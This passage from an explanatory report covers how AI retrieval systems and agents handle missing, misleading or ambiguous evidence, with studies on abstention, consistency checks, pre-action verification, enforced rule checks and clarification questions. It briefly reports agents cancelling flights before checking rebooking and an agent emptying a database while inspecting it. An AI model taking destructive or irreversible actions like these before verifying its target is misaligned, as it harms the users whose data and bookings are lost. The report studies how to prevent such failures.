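Telling a model to decline is still unreliable, at least for small models. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of those questions anyway. They also refused up to 29.7 percent of the questions that the documents answered.

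Their alternative, RINSE, scores the documents before any model writes an answer. It combines three signals:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question;
- whether any passage offers an answer; and
- whether a small language model, given all the passages together, treats them as sufficient.

RINSE scored the sufficient version of a case higher than the insufficient version 83.7 percent of the time. The figure was 78.4 percent for a much larger model that judged sufficiency directly. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so a system could run it on every search.

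The same work shows that an easy test can make a method look better than it is. Counting how many of the question's words appear in a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 percent of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, the figure fell to 57.3 percent, close to guessing. A page about a namesake is a similarly hard case, and it might pass all three of RINSE's checks because it covers the question and offers an answer.

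A single verdict on the whole question can also be too coarse. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the documents only partly cover, where a system should answer some parts and decline others. If a user asks when Reyes qualified and whether he has ever faced disciplinary action, the clinic's website may answer only the first part.

#### Sufficient but wrong

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares missing evidence with misleading evidence on the same questions. In the misleading version of a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the software replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in one passage and added four passages without an answer. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, received these passages under different instructions and checks.

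| Instruction or check | Answered despite the misleading passage | Otherwise correct answers withheld when the passages were good |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Decline if the passages lack the information | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Compare the passages with the model's answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

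With the simple instruction to decline, the models answered at most 1 percent of questions when the evidence was missing. They had learned to detect missing evidence, but the misleading passage seemed to supply it. They repeated the planted name in 63 percent of the answers they gave with that passage.

The last two checks helped because the model could compare the passages with something else, but they lost between a third and a half of the correct answers. They also depend on the model's memory. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95 percent of the questions in one test set when it had no documents, and on that set the first memory check lowered its answer rate only from 13.6 to 13.0 percent. A model would usually have no memory of a physiotherapist in Bristol to compare with the passages.

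A passage with a swapped name is false, unlike an accurate page about a real namesake. The lesson about gaps probably still applies, because neither text has a gap.

### Do repeated answers agree?

Another common test is to have the model answer the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. This can reveal guessing, because a model that invents a birth date may invent a different one each time. But a model that receives the same wrong page every time will probably give the same wrong answer, so the test can miss the mismatch.

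*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) calls this retrieval-state lock-in. In one example, a model was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, who has a temple next door, and the model gave his name in all five attempts.

The reason is visible in the formula for how likely an answer is:

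P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, documents) × P(documents | question)

The sum includes every set of documents that the search might return. If the search always returns the same set, that set has probability 1 and the other terms are zero. Repeated attempts then measure only how consistently the model interprets those documents, and can't show that the search should have returned others.

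Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from six test sets five times each. With ordinary embedding search, all five attempts gave the same wrong answer in 59 percent of the errors. With a system that searches a network of entities and their relations, the figure was 42 percent. More attempts helped little. In a test with 20 attempts on one set, all 20 still gave the same wrong answer in 68 percent of the errors that embedding search made.

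These figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat a mistake from its training and some benchmark questions are ambiguous. Lock-in also includes cases where searches repeatedly find nothing and the model answers from memory, but at least 63 percent of the unanimous errors in the network system followed searches that had found something.

Julka then accepted an answer only if it passed three checks. The attempts had to agree fairly closely, the passages on balance couldn't contradict the answer, and the network had to connect the answer to the entities in the question. Of the accepted answers, 91.9 percent were correct, compared with 69.7 percent of all answers. But the rule accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers. More than half of the 86 came from the medical test set used to tune the third check, and 31 of the 38 accepted from the other sets were correct.

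In the Osireion case, only the second check flagged a problem, because the passages contradicted the answer. In another case, no check flagged anything, because both the passages and the network supported the wrong entity. Namesakes probably lead to the same result. For example, the tribunal notice fully supports the statement that Daniel Reyes was suspended, even if the question is about a different Daniel Reyes.

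Repeated attempts would be more useful if the system changed the search each time. It could search for Reyes with "Bristol", then with his registration number, and compare the results. If the suspension appears only when the system searches for the name alone, the notice may be about someone else. None of these studies tested this method on namesakes.

### Checking the target before acting

An agent can often inspect a target, but it has to do so before changing it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which determined whether the agent should act or stop.

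In one pair of tasks, the agent must confirm in a registry that the 2024 draft of a policy is the approved version, then write a briefing from it. In the other task, the file is marked 2024 but the registry lists 2025 as the approved version, so the agent should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in fewer than half. The pairs cover eight reasons to stop, including broken tools and missing information, so these scores don't measure mistaken identity alone.

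Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then reported that there was no suitable seat. Liu and colleagues divide tools into those that look something up, verify a condition or change something. Where possible, an agent should finish its lookups and checks before it changes anything.

#### Identifiers instead of names

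Once an agent has matched a name to an entity, it should use a unique identifier for that entity in every later step. If two people are named Khalid Mehmood, an agent that keeps using the identity number of one can't switch to the other just because a later search ranks him first. However, if the first match was wrong, the agent will use the wrong identifier for the whole task.

People also have trouble checking identifiers such as the code in the PocketOS agent's request. Before a deletion, the software should look up the code and display what it stands for, such as "live customer database, last changed two minutes ago".

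#### A read-only look at the live system

An agent can check instructions by comparing the conditions a guide depends on with the system at hand, much as it would compare two people. In the invented full-disk example, the agent was about to follow the guide for invoice-web on invoice-worker.

| What the guide depends on | Read-only check | Result on invoice-worker |
|---|---|---|
| The server is invoice-web | Look up the server's name | Contradiction |
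| The "pending" folder holds preview images | List some of the files | Contradiction: they are invoices |
| The program can recreate the files | Search its documentation | Missing |

The agent should stop if it finds either contradiction, or if an answer is missing and the next step can't be undone. Only the first condition is likely to appear in the guide, perhaps in its title. The agent has to find the others by working out what would make each destructive step safe.

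The check can fail if it and the action reach different systems, for example because two programs use different settings files. The agent may also be wrong about what is read-only, as Wisp's agent was when it emptied a database while trying to inspect it. Using a read-only login is safer than trusting the agent's judgment.

#### Dry runs

A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. Terraform, the program in Grigorev's accident, can show which resources a "destroy" command would delete. Grigorev expected the command to delete only duplicates, but the list would have included the live course database.

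A dry run helps only if someone knows what the list should contain and checks it. A dry run on invoice-worker might list 3,000 files in the "pending" folder, as the guide would lead an agent to expect. The mistake might be visible in the file names but not in the count. Some actions have no real dry run. An email program can display a draft addressed to the wrong Alex, but the draft will look normal.

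#### Turning instructions into enforced checks

Agents don't reliably follow written warnings, so software can enforce them. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that converts a project's instruction file into checks:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone.
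3. Other models turn most rules into short programs. Some inspect the agent's commands, and others inspect its code or the structure of the project.
4. When the agent enters a forbidden command, the software blocks it and displays the rule. Rules that require judgment produce only a warning.

With ContextCov, 88.3 percent of an agent's final changes on 300 programming tasks followed all the rules that ContextCov could check. This fell to 67.0 percent when the agent received only the instruction file, and to 50.3 percent when a second language model criticised its work. These scores favour ContextCov because its own checks produced them. Its advantage was smaller on an independent measure, the number of tasks solved, which was 172 with ContextCov and 159 and 157 in the other two setups.

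The checks raise some false alarms. People examined 384 apparent violations in existing code and confirmed 82.8 percent of them. ContextCov also applies unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival programs throughout the project.

ContextCov's main limitation for referent confusion is that it enforces whatever the file contains, without checking whether the rules belong to this project or are still current. If the file is outdated or comes from another system, enforcement makes the mistake harder to avoid. The same technique could enforce scope, for example by blocking deletions in "pending" unless the server's name is invoice-web. The checks can already inspect a command and its settings before it runs, but Sharma didn't test rules of this kind.

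### Do models ask when they should?

If these checks leave the matter open, the user can often settle it in a few words. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised around 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when the task was to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models retrieved passages made them ask even less often.

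Some questions in the study are ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", which could refer to several fictional characters. The results don't show separately how often models asked for clarification on these questions. But when models explained why a question was ambiguous, nearly all of them cited shared names more often than people did. So failing to think of namesakes doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently.

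In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in newer research agents. They removed details such as a time or place from research questions and gave them to three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4. The agents often carried on without asking, even when they recognised that something was missing, and their reports met the original need less well. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't fall significantly, so a citation check would not have exposed the problem.

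Such omissions are common. Wen and colleagues also collected 203 cases in which a researcher revised a question after receiving an answer. In 176 of them, the final version included information missing from the first, and in 45 percent of those 176, that information concerned scope.

#### Teaching models to ask

In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only told to ask for clarification either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the original query was ambiguous.

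*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values a question by how far the reply shifts the model's belief towards what the user wants. By this standard, if a user asks an agent to email Alex, "Could you clarify?" is a poor question, while "Do you mean Alex Chen on the launch team or Alex Kumar in support?" is a good one.

How often a model asks for clarification is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right time. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced a model that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0 percent of all cases. Other methods that produced questions about equally often differed substantially in how accurately their models decided when to ask.

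A system can also succeed while asking fewer questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model matched GPT-5's success rate on unclear programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how patient real users would be.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, their completion rate on tasks with unclear goals would rise by 15.4 percentage points, but they would still break nearly as many constraints.

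### When is a question worth asking?

As with the entity gate, a question is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong target times the harm exceeds the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the agent has the right target, E the cost of acting on the wrong one, and Q the cost of asking. If the user's reply always settles the matter, the agent should act when (1 − p) × E is less than Q, which gives the rule:

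act only if p > 1 − Q/E

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time, while opening the wrong customer's record, noticing the mistake and closing it takes 20 seconds. Q/E is then 3 and the threshold is −2. Every probability exceeds −2, so the agent should never ask before a harmless lookup.

When a system estimates the harm an error could do, it should include what may happen if somebody relies on the result. Opening the notice about Daniel J. Reyes does no damage, but wrongly telling an employer that the Bristol physiotherapist was suspended could make him lose his job.

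Suppose that recovering from a mistaken deletion takes 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. The threshold is then 1 − 1/6,000, or about 99.98 percent. An agent that is 95 percent sure should ask, because asking takes one minute and acting would lead to an average of 300 minutes of recovery time.

#### Why the probability has to be right

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that targets it rates at 95 percent are right 95 percent of the time. If an agent reports 99.99 percent but is right only 95 percent of the time, the rule lets it delete, again with an average loss of 300 minutes. A score for how well a candidate fits, like those in the entity gate, isn't a probability until somebody has compared it with results.

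A model's stated confidence may not be reliable enough. Julka forced the search to rely on the network alone and then asked the model how confident it was. Its replies distinguished right answers from wrong ones well on medical questions, but little better than chance on questions that required several facts from Wikipedia.

The threshold for deletion is also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that an agent picks the wrong target less than once in 6,000 times, a company would need about 18,000 test cases without an error. Few companies will have that many for their own customers and databases, so their agents should ask before every permanent deletion, however high the agent's confidence.

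#### What constant asking does to users

The rule so far assumes that the user always answers correctly. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may start clicking "yes" without checking. If the user approves a wrong target with probability e, asking costs Q + eE, and the rule becomes:

act only if p > 1 − e − Q/E

When e is 2 percent, asking before the deletion leads to an average loss of 121 minutes instead of one, and the threshold falls to about 98 percent. The deletion is just as dangerous, but the question protects against it much less. Needless questions about lookups can therefore make the question about a deletion less useful. That question should also include the details that distinguish the target, because "Delete the database?" gives the user nothing to check.

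A company can also make mistakes less damaging. Railway's 48-hour delay lets customers reverse a deletion. If that takes ten minutes, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.98 to 90 percent, so an agent that is right 95 percent of the time can go ahead.
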